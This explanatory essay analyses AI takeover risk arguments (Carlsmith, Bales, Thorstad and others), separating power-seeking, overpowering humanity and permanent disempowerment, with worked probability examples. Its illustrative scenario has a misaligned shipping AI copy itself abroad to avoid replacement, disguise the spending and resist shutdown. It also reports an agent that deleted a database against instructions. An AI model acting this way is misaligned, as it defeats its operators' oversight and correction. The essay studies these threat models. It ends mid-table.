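# How AI risk arguments divide power-seeking, overpowering humanity and permanent disempowerment

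## Three claims inside the argument that AI could take over

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize power and leave humanity unable to run its own affairs. Computer scientists and philosophers have debated whether this could happen since at least the late 2000s, and some have estimated its probability. A common method is to write the argument as a chain of premises, estimate the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the results.

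Towards the end of such a chain are three claims that are easy to confuse: AI systems seek power that their makers never meant them to have, they gain enough of it to overpower humanity, and humanity never gets it back. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make roughly this division, asking separately why AI systems might seek power, why they might obtain it, and why that could lead to catastrophe. Other authors cover all three claims with one premise, usually called takeover. A split chain spreads the three claims over more than one premise, while a folded chain covers them all with one.

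### One story with several endings

Suppose a shipping company runs its fleet with an AI system that books cargo, hires contractors and rents the computing it needs. Its developers wanted goods to arrive on time, but training gave it the slightly different objective of keeping the score on the delivery dashboard high. The company later decides to replace the system. A replacement might let the score drop, so the system copies itself to servers abroad, which it rents with company money and records as fuel expenses.

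Over the next year the copies earn money, break into other networks and come to run power grids, ports and payment systems on several continents. Governments notice and try to shut them down, but fail because the copies cut off electricity and communications wherever anyone organises against them. Even armies and engineers working together cannot remove them. The copies then automate the factories that make their chips, watch for new resistance and stay in charge for good.

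The story could also have stopped in the first month if an accountant had asked why the fuel bill had doubled and engineers had found and deleted the copies. The system would then have sought power but gained very little. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contrasts an easy case of this kind with a hard one. In the easy case, an AI system tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, and the laboratory notices and shuts it down. In the hard case, the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world and might be very difficult to get rid of.

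Alternatively, the copies control the power grids and the banks for a month, and nobody can stop them during that time. But they depend on spare parts that they cannot make. Electrical transformers fail, the copies lose one region after another, and people take the networks back.

That month might kill a great many people, but it would not meet the definition of permanent disempowerment in Sienicki and Sienicki (2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that "a finite interruption of control" is not enough. Humanity has to lose both its influence over the course of civilization and every realistic means of restoring it. The paper adds that evidence for one step of such a story does not automatically support the rest, which seems right. A test that catches an AI system copying itself is relevant to the first claim, but it provides little evidence about how governments would fare against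 the copies and almost no evidence about spare parts.

### Terms that the story relies on

The shipping system is misaligned. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Bales and colleagues describe a boat-racing program that fits this definition. Its designers rewarded it for points in a video game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock does not fit, because its objectives are not at fault. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that some authors apply the term "misaligned" to a system's goals and others to its behaviour. Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad's mild case is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is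 little cause for concern.

Misalignment alone does not establish the first claim, that AI systems will seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns, but in certain storms sends electricity to only one. This could do serious harm, yet the system does not try to gain anything or resist correction. The reason to expect power-seeking is that money, computing power and continued operation help with a very wide range of objectives, so a system may pursue them as a means to its own goal. Even a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants, as Bales and colleagues note. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

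Thorstad thinks people infer too much from the usefulness of power. An agent that would benefit from power will not necessarily seek it, let alone seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because the welfare of others and the rule of law matter too. The argument for takeover needs the strongest version of the claim, but the usefulness of power directly supports only the weakest.

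Carlsmith's argument concerns APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and its model of the world is accurate enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, also plans, but it isn't strategically aware because it models only the game.

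An existential catastrophe is the destruction or drastic, lasting reduction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord. Extinction would normally count, and so could a future in which people live comfortably but have no say in anything important. Some arguments address in a separate premise whether permanent rule by AI would have to be a catastrophe.

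### Multiplying the stages

Let A be the event that the system seeks power, B the event that it overpowers humanity, and C the event that humanity never recovers control. The multiplication rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

where "P(B given A)" means the probability of B on the supposition that A has happened. The rule comes straight from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) returns P(A and B). For a third event, a probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses a trick that matters later on: treat the first two events as one composite event, apply the two-event rule to that composite and the third event, then break the composite up again.

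A card example from the online textbook chapter *Multiplication rule* shows the effect of the suppositions. The probability that the first four cards from a shuffled deck include no ace is 48/52 × 47/51 × 46/50 × 45/49, or about 0.719. The fractions change because each is based on the cards left after the earlier draws.

For the shipping system, imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. The figures below are arbitrary, and we assume for now that people can lose control only in the way the story describes.

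| How the story ends | Futures out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| The system never seeks power | 500 |
| It seeks power and people stop it | 300 |
| It overpowers humanity, and people later recover control | 100 |
| It overpowers humanity for good | 100 |

The system seeks power in 500 of the 1,000 futures, so P(A) is 50%. It overpowers humanity in 200 of those 500, so P(B given A) is 40%. The loss is permanent in 100 of those 200, so P(C given A and B) is 50%. The product of the three probabilities is 50% × 40% × 50% = 10%, which matches the 100 futures out of 1,000 in the last row.

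The rule does not require the stages to be independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki note of their own two-stage version. A system able to beat every government on Earth is probably also good at keeping what it has won, and the third factor should account for that. The calculation goes wrong if the second and third probabilities don't suppose that the earlier stages have happened. Across all 1,000 futures, overpowering has a probability of 20% and permanent loss a probability of 10%. Someone who multiplied 50% by 20% by 10% would get 1%, a tenth of the right answer.

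Now fold the last two stages together. Of the 500 futures in which the system seeks power, 100 end in permanent loss. A single premise, "given that it seeks power, it takes over for good", therefore gets 20%, and 50% × 20% is 10% again. Folding the first two stages instead gives 20% × 50%, and one premise for everything gives 10% outright. This is the composite-event trick in reverse:

P(B and C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

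A factor that combines several others equals their product, so splitting or combining factors cannot change the total for someone with consistent beliefs about the same events. Carlsmith wrote out one argument with six premises and again with three, and reached about 5% both times. The totals matched partly because Carlsmith was trying to keep the two sets of numbers consistent, so the match is weak evidence about what other people would do.

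### Why the choice still matters

People have no table of 1,000 futures to count from when they estimate these probabilities. Someone asked for the probability of takeover in one go may picture the copies winning and answer 25% without thinking about the spare parts. If asked about every stage, the same person may pull each answer towards the middle and end up with a total that is too low. Carlsmith mentions both dangers, which come from how people estimate and not from the rule itself.

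Even a careful estimate of the probability of takeover depends on how the word is defined. If the version in which the copies rule for a month counts as a takeover, the table gives a probability of 20%. If only permanent control counts, the probability is 10%. The underlying beliefs are the same in both cases, so two published estimates of "takeover" may differ only because they use different definitions.

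The chain also leaves out some routes to permanent disempowerment. Suppose that in 20 of the 500 futures where no system seeks power, people hand one decision after another to AI because it decides faster and better, until they can no longer take those decisions back. The loss is just as permanent, even though nobody seized power. The total is now 12%, while the chain through A, B and C still gives 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that an estimate include a second term for routes outside the chain, unless the estimator explicitly assumes that term is zero. Carlsmith likewise treats the result of the six premises as a lower bound, partly because a system too limited to qualify as an APS system might also seek power. A loosely worded takeover premise may unintentionally include some of these routes.

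A reader who wants only an overall risk estimate, perhaps to compare AI with other risks, can use a chain that combines several claims into one step, provided whoever made the estimate considered each of those claims.

Combining the three claims into a single probability makes it much harder to find where two people disagree. One person might be certain that the system would seek power, give it a 20% chance of overpowering humanity if it did, and give a 50% chance that the loss would then be permanent. Another might give power-seeking a 20% chance and overpowering humanity a 50% chance, and be certain that the loss would be permanent. Both arrive at 10%, though they disagree about every stage. Carlsmith gives numbers rather than phrases like "significant risk" largely to make this kind of disagreement productive.

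Published arguments differ in how clearly they separate the claims that AI will seek power, that it will overpower humanity, and that humanity's disempowerment will be permanent. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) goes in one step from misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) to a likely takeover catastrophe. According to the paper, anyone who rejects this step has to say that misaligned AGI is unlikely to seek power excessively. But a reader could accept that the AGI would seek power and still expect it to lose, an objection that would be easier to place if the step were split. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, does separate seeking power from gaining it. One of its claims is that AI systems may seek power and aim to disempower humanity, and the next combines their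 success with existential catastrophe. Neither argument has a separate claim that would cover a takeover from which people recover after a month.

Splitting the risk into three factors also helps with prevention, because different measures lower different factors. Better training lowers P(A). Suspicious accountants lower P(B given A). Backups, and repair crews that only people can direct, lower P(C given A and B). Halving any one of the three halves the product, from 10% to 5%, so the choice of which to work on depends on which one money and effort can actually lower. The risk halves only for this route. When the 20 futures of gradual handover are included, the overall risk falls by slightly less than half, from 12% to 7%.

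## Defining power-seeking, overpowering and permanent disempowerment

The shipping system's copies ran the power grids for a month, and whether that counted as taking over depended on the definition. The same problem comes up at every stage of the chain. A workable definition lets two people who know all the facts agree on whether the event happened, even if one had given it a 2% chance beforehand and the other 80%.

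### When a system counts as seeking power

Before the company decides to replace it, the shipping system is disposed to seek power but has not yet tried to, since it would copy itself abroad only if it learned of a replacement. Carlsmith calls a system "fully PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if no physically possible input would cause misaligned power-seeking, and "practically PS-aligned" if none of the inputs it actually receives will. The shipping system is never fully PS-aligned, but it would have been practically PS-aligned if the company had gone bankrupt before anyone thought of replacing it.

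A premise about dispositions should get a higher probability than one about attempts, because a system with the disposition may never meet a trigger. If there is an 80% chance that companies deploy systems with the disposition, and a 50% chance that one of those systems then meets a trigger, the chance of an attempt is 40%. Multiplying the 80% directly by the probability that an attempt succeeds leaves out the 50% and doubles the result.

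An attempt is an active effort to gain or keep power, such as making backup copies, breaking out of a closed environment or resisting a shutdown. An attempt that the designers intended is not misaligned. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players played hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to lock away the ramps that seekers used to get past their defences. The hiders were grabbing resources, but the trainers weren't trying to discourage that, so it would be odd to call it misaligned.

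Intention is harder to define when developers release a system even though they think it quite likely to seize money or computers. Carlsmith counts such seizures as unintended, but admits that this isn't a particularly principled choice. A premise has to classify these cases somehow, because Carlsmith expects reckless releases to be one source of trouble.

We also need to decide whether failed attempts count as power-seeking. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines loss of control so that a blocked action doesn't count. The agent must do something its operator hasn't authorised, the action must visibly change something outside the agent, and no safeguard may interrupt the change. Investigators can check this from records, without relying on the agent's account. The definition works well for loss of control but poorly for power-seeking. If a firewall stops the shipping system from copying itself,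 the system has still sought power. Conversely, an agent that deletes a customer database by mistake has escaped its operator's control without seeking power.

### What a damage threshold measures

Some arguments count only power-seeking attempts with large effects. Carlsmith's premise requires misaligned power-seeking to cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total, while *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a similar premise with no threshold. A misaligned AI's failed attempt to open a Bitcoin wallet would satisfy the review's premise. That premise should therefore have a higher probability than Carlsmith's, and the premise after it should have a lower probability than Carlsmith's next premise, because most of the attempts that count would be small.

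A dollar threshold measures harm, not power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, though the virus did not seek power. Carlsmith's threshold also applies to total damage, so 10,000 incidents costing $100 million each would reach it even if engineers had contained each one within a day.

A damage threshold can also miss cases where humanity loses power without much destruction. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that some transitions to an enforced dystopia might involve little bloodshed or economic damage. AI systems that gained power by selling useful services could even make the economy grow. Taken literally, an argument that requires $1 trillion of damage before disempowerment excludes such cases.

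Economic damage is also a poor measure of how long a loss of control lasts. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Because they used the same estimate of economic damage for both, a brief disaster can't score high on severity and low on persistence. They concede that economic damage may not be the perfect proxy.

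An alternative is to grade an attempt by what would happen if it succeeded, as Thorstad does in his wording of the strongest version of instrumental convergence. A bid for world domination that failed immediately would then count as extreme, while a small theft of computing power would not, even if it accidentally crashed a stock exchange. This seems closer to what people worry about, but it requires knowing the system's ultimate goal, whereas damage can be measured without knowing that.

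### What it takes to overpower humanity

AI systems have overpowered humanity at a given time if people can no longer stop them, even by acting together. No single system has to dominate the others. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, whom humans have overpowered even though no one human or institution rules the world.

Whether AI systems could overpower humanity also depends on how well people can defend themselves. Carlsmith expects future defenders to have much better tools than those of 2021, including AI systems that still do what people ask. The definition's phrase "people, acting together" should include those tools, so that future AI is compared with the defenses of its own time.

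Overpowering is harder to define when people could still defeat an AI system, but only by accepting severe losses. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that removing them would mean shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. People could do that, but they might decide to share power with the system instead. Estimators could disagree about whether to call this overpowering or a bad bargain. The cases at the end of this section follow the strict reading, under which AI has not overpowered people who could still win by accepting such losses.

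Two official definitions of "loss of control" don't require AI to be able to overpower humanity. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, people lose control when they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a coding system that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident arguably fits the code's definition, but not the report's. Even the report's stricter definition might cover a single copy of a model that sat on an unknown server and did almost nothing, if nobody could find it.

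### Bales's three kinds of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity, and distinguishes three things disempowerment could mean.

Domination is illegitimate power over people. One person has power over another if they can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Such power can be legitimate. A decent basketball coach, for example, decides how everyone trains and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or ignore those interests. On some accounts, merely having this ability is enough for domination, so AI systems that controlled the armies and the banks would dominate humans even if they never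 gave an order. Bales thinks this passive kind of domination follows fairly readily from great AI power, and concentrates on active domination, in which the systems do give orders.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life. They can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or find meaning in what they do.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence by humanity as a whole over the decisions that shape civilization. If one human dictator still made all the important decisions, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, even though everyone else would have no influence over them.

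In one of Bales's scenarios, humans have no say in nearly everything that happens, although nobody orders them about or takes their food. They keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. Bales leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

Bales distinguishes domination, which always has a victim, from the power to do things, which one party can gain without another losing any. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich and influential while patients also benefit. Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, so even if AI will gain a great deal of power, it doesn't follow that humans will lose theirs.

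### What each kind would require

Active domination requires AI systems to have some reason to control people. They might want human labour, or they might want to prevent humans from shutting them down or building a rival. Both reasons apply only within a middle range of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Weaker systems couldn't gain power over people, while far stronger ones could do the work better themselves and would have little to fear from humans. Perhaps no system ever falls in the zone, or AI might pass through it and then leave people alone, which would make the domination temporary.

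The case for domination is also simplest if force works better than trade. People would probably retaliate against an AI system that attacked them, with help from whatever AI they still controlled. Paying people for their labour might be safer for the system, for the same reasons countries often trade with their neighbours instead of invading them.

AI systems could incapacitate people without being in the Goldilocks zone, by taking the resources that people live on. The same is true of disenfranchisement. On Bales's account, either becomes likely if some systems have broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. For example, a trading system might aim to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A system that only has to advise on one trade within the next minute would have no use for resources such as the world's farmland. Bales considers it an open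 question whether AI systems will develop broadly-scoped goals.

There are two exceptions. Many systems with modest goals could together use up the resources people need, as locusts do. A coalition of systems might also seize control for modest ends if doing so were easy enough. Bales leaves the first possibility out of the paper as too complex, and notes that the second requires strong assumptions about how powerful and well coordinated the systems would be.

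The paper ends with ten claims on which the arguments rely:

- **Goals:** some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will be broadly scoped, humans won't control those goals well enough to protect human flourishing, and the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power.
- **Means:** some goal-driven systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, such systems will outnumber humans, and humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
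- **Circumstances:** the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than peaceful cooperation, and AI systems will gain power in situations where others lose it.

Bales says radical disempowerment doesn't require all ten claims to be true, and wouldn't be certain even if they were. Multiplying their probabilities would therefore be a mistake.

### Does radical disempowerment need extremely powerful AI?

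Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment and that the case for expecting it is speculative. This seems right for a seizure of power that people resist. To take nearly all resources or all influence from humanity, AI systems would have to defeat everyone who objected and keep going long after most goals had been met.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it to AI far below superintelligence. On this definition, people can lose control without anyone else gaining it. If a fault in an AI system stops food deliveries to a city, its residents have lost some control although the AI has gained no power. This is a good reason to doubt that every kind of incapacitation requires powerful AI. But the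 paper describes degrees of control, and a city losing its food deliveries is a much smaller loss than the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

Gradual delegation, in which humans hand over decisions without any seizure, is a more serious exception. Sienicki and Sienicki note that humans might keep their formal authority but lose their actual influence as the institutions that could challenge or revise the arrangement weaken. AI would end up with enormous power, so Bales's conclusion would be literally true, but no system would have needed the ability to defeat an army. Bales excludes this route by defining takeover as an active seizure. Accepting Bales's conclusion is therefore a reason to lower the probability that AI overpowers a resisting humanity, but not to lower the separate term for routes outside the chain.

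### Three meanings of "permanent"

"Not yet reversed" describes what has happened up to some date, which anyone can check. But as Sienicki and Sienicki note, failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Showing that it is impossible requires explaining why the means of recovery would stay out of reach.

"No realistic route back" describes people's prospects at a given time, while "never reversed", the condition counted in the table of 1,000 futures, describes how the whole future turns out. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses a similar choice between defining an existential catastrophe *ex ante*, by the prospects at the time, and *ex post*, by the eventual outcome.

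The number of losses judged to have no realistic route back can differ greatly from the number that are never reversed. If 100 worlds under AI rule each have a 5% chance of recovery, an observer who regards 5% as unrealistic would call the loss permanent in all 100, but on average only 95 would never recover. If the chance were 60%, every world would clearly have a realistic route back, so the observer would call none of the losses permanent, but about 40 worlds would still never recover. If recovery usually takes decades, nearly all 100 would count as "not yet reversed" after ten years.

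Carlsmith's argument is about what happens by 2070, but nobody in 2070 will be able to observe that humanity never recovers. People would have to judge whether recovery was still a realistic prospect, and decide what "realistic" means. Carlsmith points out that a very good future might remain "open" to an AI regime only in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to someone who has no intention of doing it. If people can regain their influence only by waiting for such a regime to change its mind, recovery hardly seems realistic.

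Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment as different outcomes that can overlap. Human extinction would normally leave humans without influence too, so adding the probabilities can count the same futures twice. If permanent disempowerment has a probability of 8%, including 3 percentage points for futures in which humans die out, the combined probability of the two is 8%, not 11%.

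Carlsmith and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* both state as a separate premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Someone might accept that disempowerment would be permanent but reject this premise because they expect AI systems to create a good future, or to have valuable lives of their own. Carlsmith replies, in part, that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but that people should choose it knowingly instead of having it forced on them.

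### Four cases

In the first case, an AI system attacks banks and hospitals to avoid being replaced, and does $1.2 trillion of damage in the six weeks before engineers remove it. In the second, AI systems seize the government of one country, and the rest of the world could defeat them but prefers to avoid a war. In the third, AI systems seize control of the whole world and rule for ten years until people overthrow them. In the fourth, people everywhere are healthy and rich, but AI makes every important decision and humans have no realistic way to change that.

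| Case | More than $1 trillion of damage? | Humanity overpowered? | Takeover, if temporary rule counts? | Takeover, if only permanent rule counts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contained cyberattack | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI control of one state | Depends on the state | No | No | No |
| Global AI rule for ten years | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prosperous humans with no say | Perhaps not | Yes | Only if AI seized power | Only if AI seized power |

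The second case is the most open to dispute. The country's citizens have clearly lost control of their government, and in ordinary usage this is a takeover, but Bales's definition is about humanity. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so anyone stating a premise should specify whether it concerns a country or the species.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* defines three levels: "deviation" for minor, easily contained harm, "bounded" for great harm that people can still contain, and "strict" for maximally severe and permanent harm, such as extinction. The first three cases would all be bounded, even though AI ruled the whole world in one of them. The prosperous humans have no obvious place among these levels, because Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study.

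The last case is permanent disempowerment however it came about, but it is a takeover only if AI seized power. Someone might assign a 3% chance to ten years of global AI rule and a 4% chance to the case of the prosperous humans, and think half of that 4% would come through gradual delegation rather than seizure. They could then truthfully report a 5% chance of takeover if temporary rule counts, a 2% chance if it has to be permanent, and a 4% chance of permanent disempowerment.

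## Chains that give the steps separate premises

Anyone who splits the argument into separate premises has to decide which premise each of these events belongs to. Carlsmith's 2021 version has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. Other authors have since shortened, relabelled and rearranged it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that every premise so far is true |
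| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek unintended power on the inputs they meet are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
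| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. The 65% for premise 1 rests on forecasts of AI progress from 2021 or earlier, and Carlsmith invites readers with different forecasts to replace it. Premise 2 could be false if collections of narrow, specialised systems do most of the work. Carlsmith gives premise 3 only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, and regulation and liability to make companies wary of the rest.

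These numbers are rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations were salient that day.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, but the update doesn't include new probabilities for the individual premises. Faster AI progress can't quite explain the change by itself, because if premises 1 and 2 were certain and the other four stayed the same, the total would be 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%. Either Carlsmith became more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or the new total includes the percentage point or two that Carlsmith suggests adding in the report for scenarios that don't fit the premises. Bales and colleagues still cited the figure of more than 10% in 2024.

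Multiplying only premises 4 to 6 gives Carlsmith's end-of-chain probability, 24.7%. This is the chance that those three premises all hold, given that misaligned systems are hard to avoid. It is better than the total probability for comparing authors who wrote in different years, because it depends much less on when they expected advanced AI to arrive.

### Premise 4 is mostly about deployment and damage

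Thorstad labels premise 4 "Power-Seeking", but power-seeking enters the chain in premise 3, which describes systems that would seek power on inputs they'd receive if deployed. Premise 4 adds that somebody deploys such systems and that their power-seeking causes more than $1 trillion of damage.

Reaching the damage threshold in premise 4 requires a good deal of success. Carlsmith compares the threshold to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at roughly $770 billion. If an accountant catches the shipping system in its first month, the system has sought power but contributed almost nothing towards that threshold.

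Carlsmith's reasons for doubting premise 4 fit this reading. People may respond well to smaller incidents before a large one happens. The systems may have short time horizons or limited abilities. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. Of these, only short time horizons have much to do with what the systems want.

It would therefore be a mistake to read the 65% as the probability that misaligned AI seeks power. Someone who did might multiply it by a 50% chance that an attempt gets past the first line of defence, which would count the early failures twice and wrongly halve the total.

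The position of premise 3 also affects where an objection belongs. According to Thorstad, the leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 both appeal to instrumental convergence. A reader who rejects that idea should assign premise 3 a lower probability. Premise 4 supposes that premise 3 is true, so lowering the probability of premise 4 for the same reason would count the doubt twice. Doubts about whether AI systems would seek *enough* power to do great harm belong in premise 4 or premise 5.

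### Premise 5 joins overpowering to permanence

Because premise 5 includes the word "permanently", it requires both that AI systems overpower humanity and that humanity stays overpowered. Carlsmith's 40% is the probability of both together. For example, a 50% chance that AI systems would overpower humanity if they had already done $1 trillion of damage, and an 80% chance that the loss would then be permanent, would give the same figure.

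Carlsmith's discussion is mainly about the first event. The report describes the difficult step as the one from "seeks power" to "gets/keeps power", and then discusses eleven factors that affect whether AI could take that step, such as secrecy, hacking, money and control over automated factories. Most of these concern getting power. The explanation for the 40% is also about stopping AI before it wins, since Carlsmith thinks a world that has suffered this much damage is in a dire position but might still respond effectively.

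Carlsmith briefly discusses keeping power in a passage about compromise. If people couldn't remove a misaligned system, they might agree to share power with it. Carlsmith doubts this arrangement would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its power, and its continued presence would give it chances to do so. This suggests Carlsmith would consider permanence fairly likely, but the report has no separate probability for it.

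### When "permanent" becomes "full"

Premise 5 in the abstract of the same report is that the problem will scale to the "full disempowerment" of humanity. Full disempowerment need not be permanent, since it could end after ten years, for example.

*Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* is Carlsmith's condensed version of the report, written for an essay collection from Oxford University Press. Thorstad, who dates this version to 2025, takes the premises directly from it and also uses the shorter wording, "full disempowerment". Thorstad mentions permanence only when describing the kind of power-seeking that the argument needs.

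Nobody in this exchange seems to have changed their mind about the argument's purpose, but the wording matters to anyone who assigns probabilities to the steps. For example, a reader might give overpowering humanity 50% and permanence 80%, in a case where a temporary loss of power is not an existential catastrophe.

| How the reader treats the wording | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Premises 5 and 6 together |
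| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise 5 requires permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Premise 5 requires full disempowerment, and premise 6 allows for recovery | 50% | 76% | 38% |
| Premise 5 requires full disempowerment, but premise 6 stays at 95% | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |

In the second row, the reader has moved permanence into premise 6, which is fine. The third row omits permanence from the chain, so with Carlsmith's numbers for the first four premises, the total rises from 5.1% to 6.4% even though the reader's beliefs have not changed.

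Thorstad also removes the suppositions, so each premise becomes a plain claim about the future. This does no harm in a paper that assigns no probabilities, but anyone who wants to multiply the premises' probabilities has to restore the suppositions.

A summary can change the event even more. *Summary*, by the blogger rileyharris (2023), reduces the argument to three events, the last of which is that misaligned systems might seek power in high-impact ways, "perhaps to the point of completely disempowering humanity". It gives Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% as the chance that all three occur. Because of the word "perhaps", a literal reader could count a trillion-dollar disaster that people contained as the last event. On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, a disaster of at least that size had a 13.5% probability, more than twice that of the existential catastrophe.

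### Premise 6 is largely a value judgment

Whether humanity's permanent loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe depends heavily on what makes a future good. Thorstad lists several ways to deny that it would be. Some philosophers think that creating people with good lives doesn't make the world better, so a future without those people may be no loss. Others think that our descendants might mostly suffer, or that whatever replaces us might be wiser and more numerous.

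Carlsmith notes that Ord wants "humanity", in the definition of existential catastrophe, to include new kinds of moral agents that humans create. If misaligned AI systems qualify, a good future run by them might still fulfil humanity's potential.

Premise 6 is partly a factual question about what AI systems would do with a world they controlled. Carlsmith rejects the hopeful argument that all sufficiently intelligent systems converge on the same objectives because those objectives are right. A program that tries to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "good". Other grounds for optimism, such as the possibility that AI systems would feel pleasure or share some human values, are harder to dismiss, and Carlsmith does not examine them in detail.

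Carlsmith admits to not having thought very much about the 95% assigned to premise 6. It makes little difference to the total, which would be 5.4% without that premise. But someone who gave premise 6 a probability of 50% and agreed with Carlsmith on the first five would get 2.7%. Both would still put the chance of people losing control at 5.4%, so an estimator who wants that probability should stop at premise 5.

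### Two chains that separate seeking from damage

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Rose Hadshar sets Carlsmith's premises beside a slightly different list of claims and deliberately matches the two only loosely. Premise 1 corresponds to four claims, about timelines, capabilities, goal-directedness and awareness. Premise 2, on incentives, has no counterpart.

The important change is that Hadshar separates misalignment from power-seeking. One claim is that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and another is that some of these systems will seek power to achieve their goals. An estimator can therefore directly estimate how likely misaligned AI is to seek power, which Carlsmith's chain does not allow.

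Hadshar's power-seeking claim also has no damage threshold, and Carlsmith's numbers can illustrate the effect of dropping it. Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 multiply to 26%. Suppose that, given premises 1 to 3, there is a 95% chance of some misaligned power-seeking, however small. If every route to permanent disempowerment involves more than $1 trillion of damage, the new pair must also multiply to 26%, so the disempowerment premise gets 27% instead of 40%. Combining Hadshar's wording for the first step with Carlsmith's 40% for the second would give 38%, which is far too high.

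Hadshar's review covers only the evidence for misalignment and power-seeking. It does not assess the last two claims, about permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe. Its overall conclusion that the evidence is concerning but inconclusive therefore does not apply to whether AI would overpower humanity or whether people could recover.

Bales and colleagues separate seeking power from obtaining it even more clearly. They give three reasons to expect AI to acquire power: it may be far more capable than people, it may exist in an enormous number of copies, and people may hand it power voluntarily. None of these is a reason to expect AI to *want* power, so someone estimating the risk can use them in the second step without repeating the first.

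They assign no probabilities, and their survey would need changes before anyone could multiply the probabilities of its steps together. The question of why people would deploy dangerous systems comes last in the survey but would normally come early in a chain. The survey also has no step for permanence. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers globally devastating harm as well as threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. A month of AI rule that killed a billion people would count, even if the survivors then took back control.

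### A chain of escape routes

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a much lower total, 2.6%, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a reply praising the blogger for engaging in good faith.

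The blogger lists ways in which humanity might escape and estimates how likely each is to work, supposing that the others have failed.

| Way out | Works | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Current training methods turn out to prevent catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers solve alignment with better methods | 70% | 30% |
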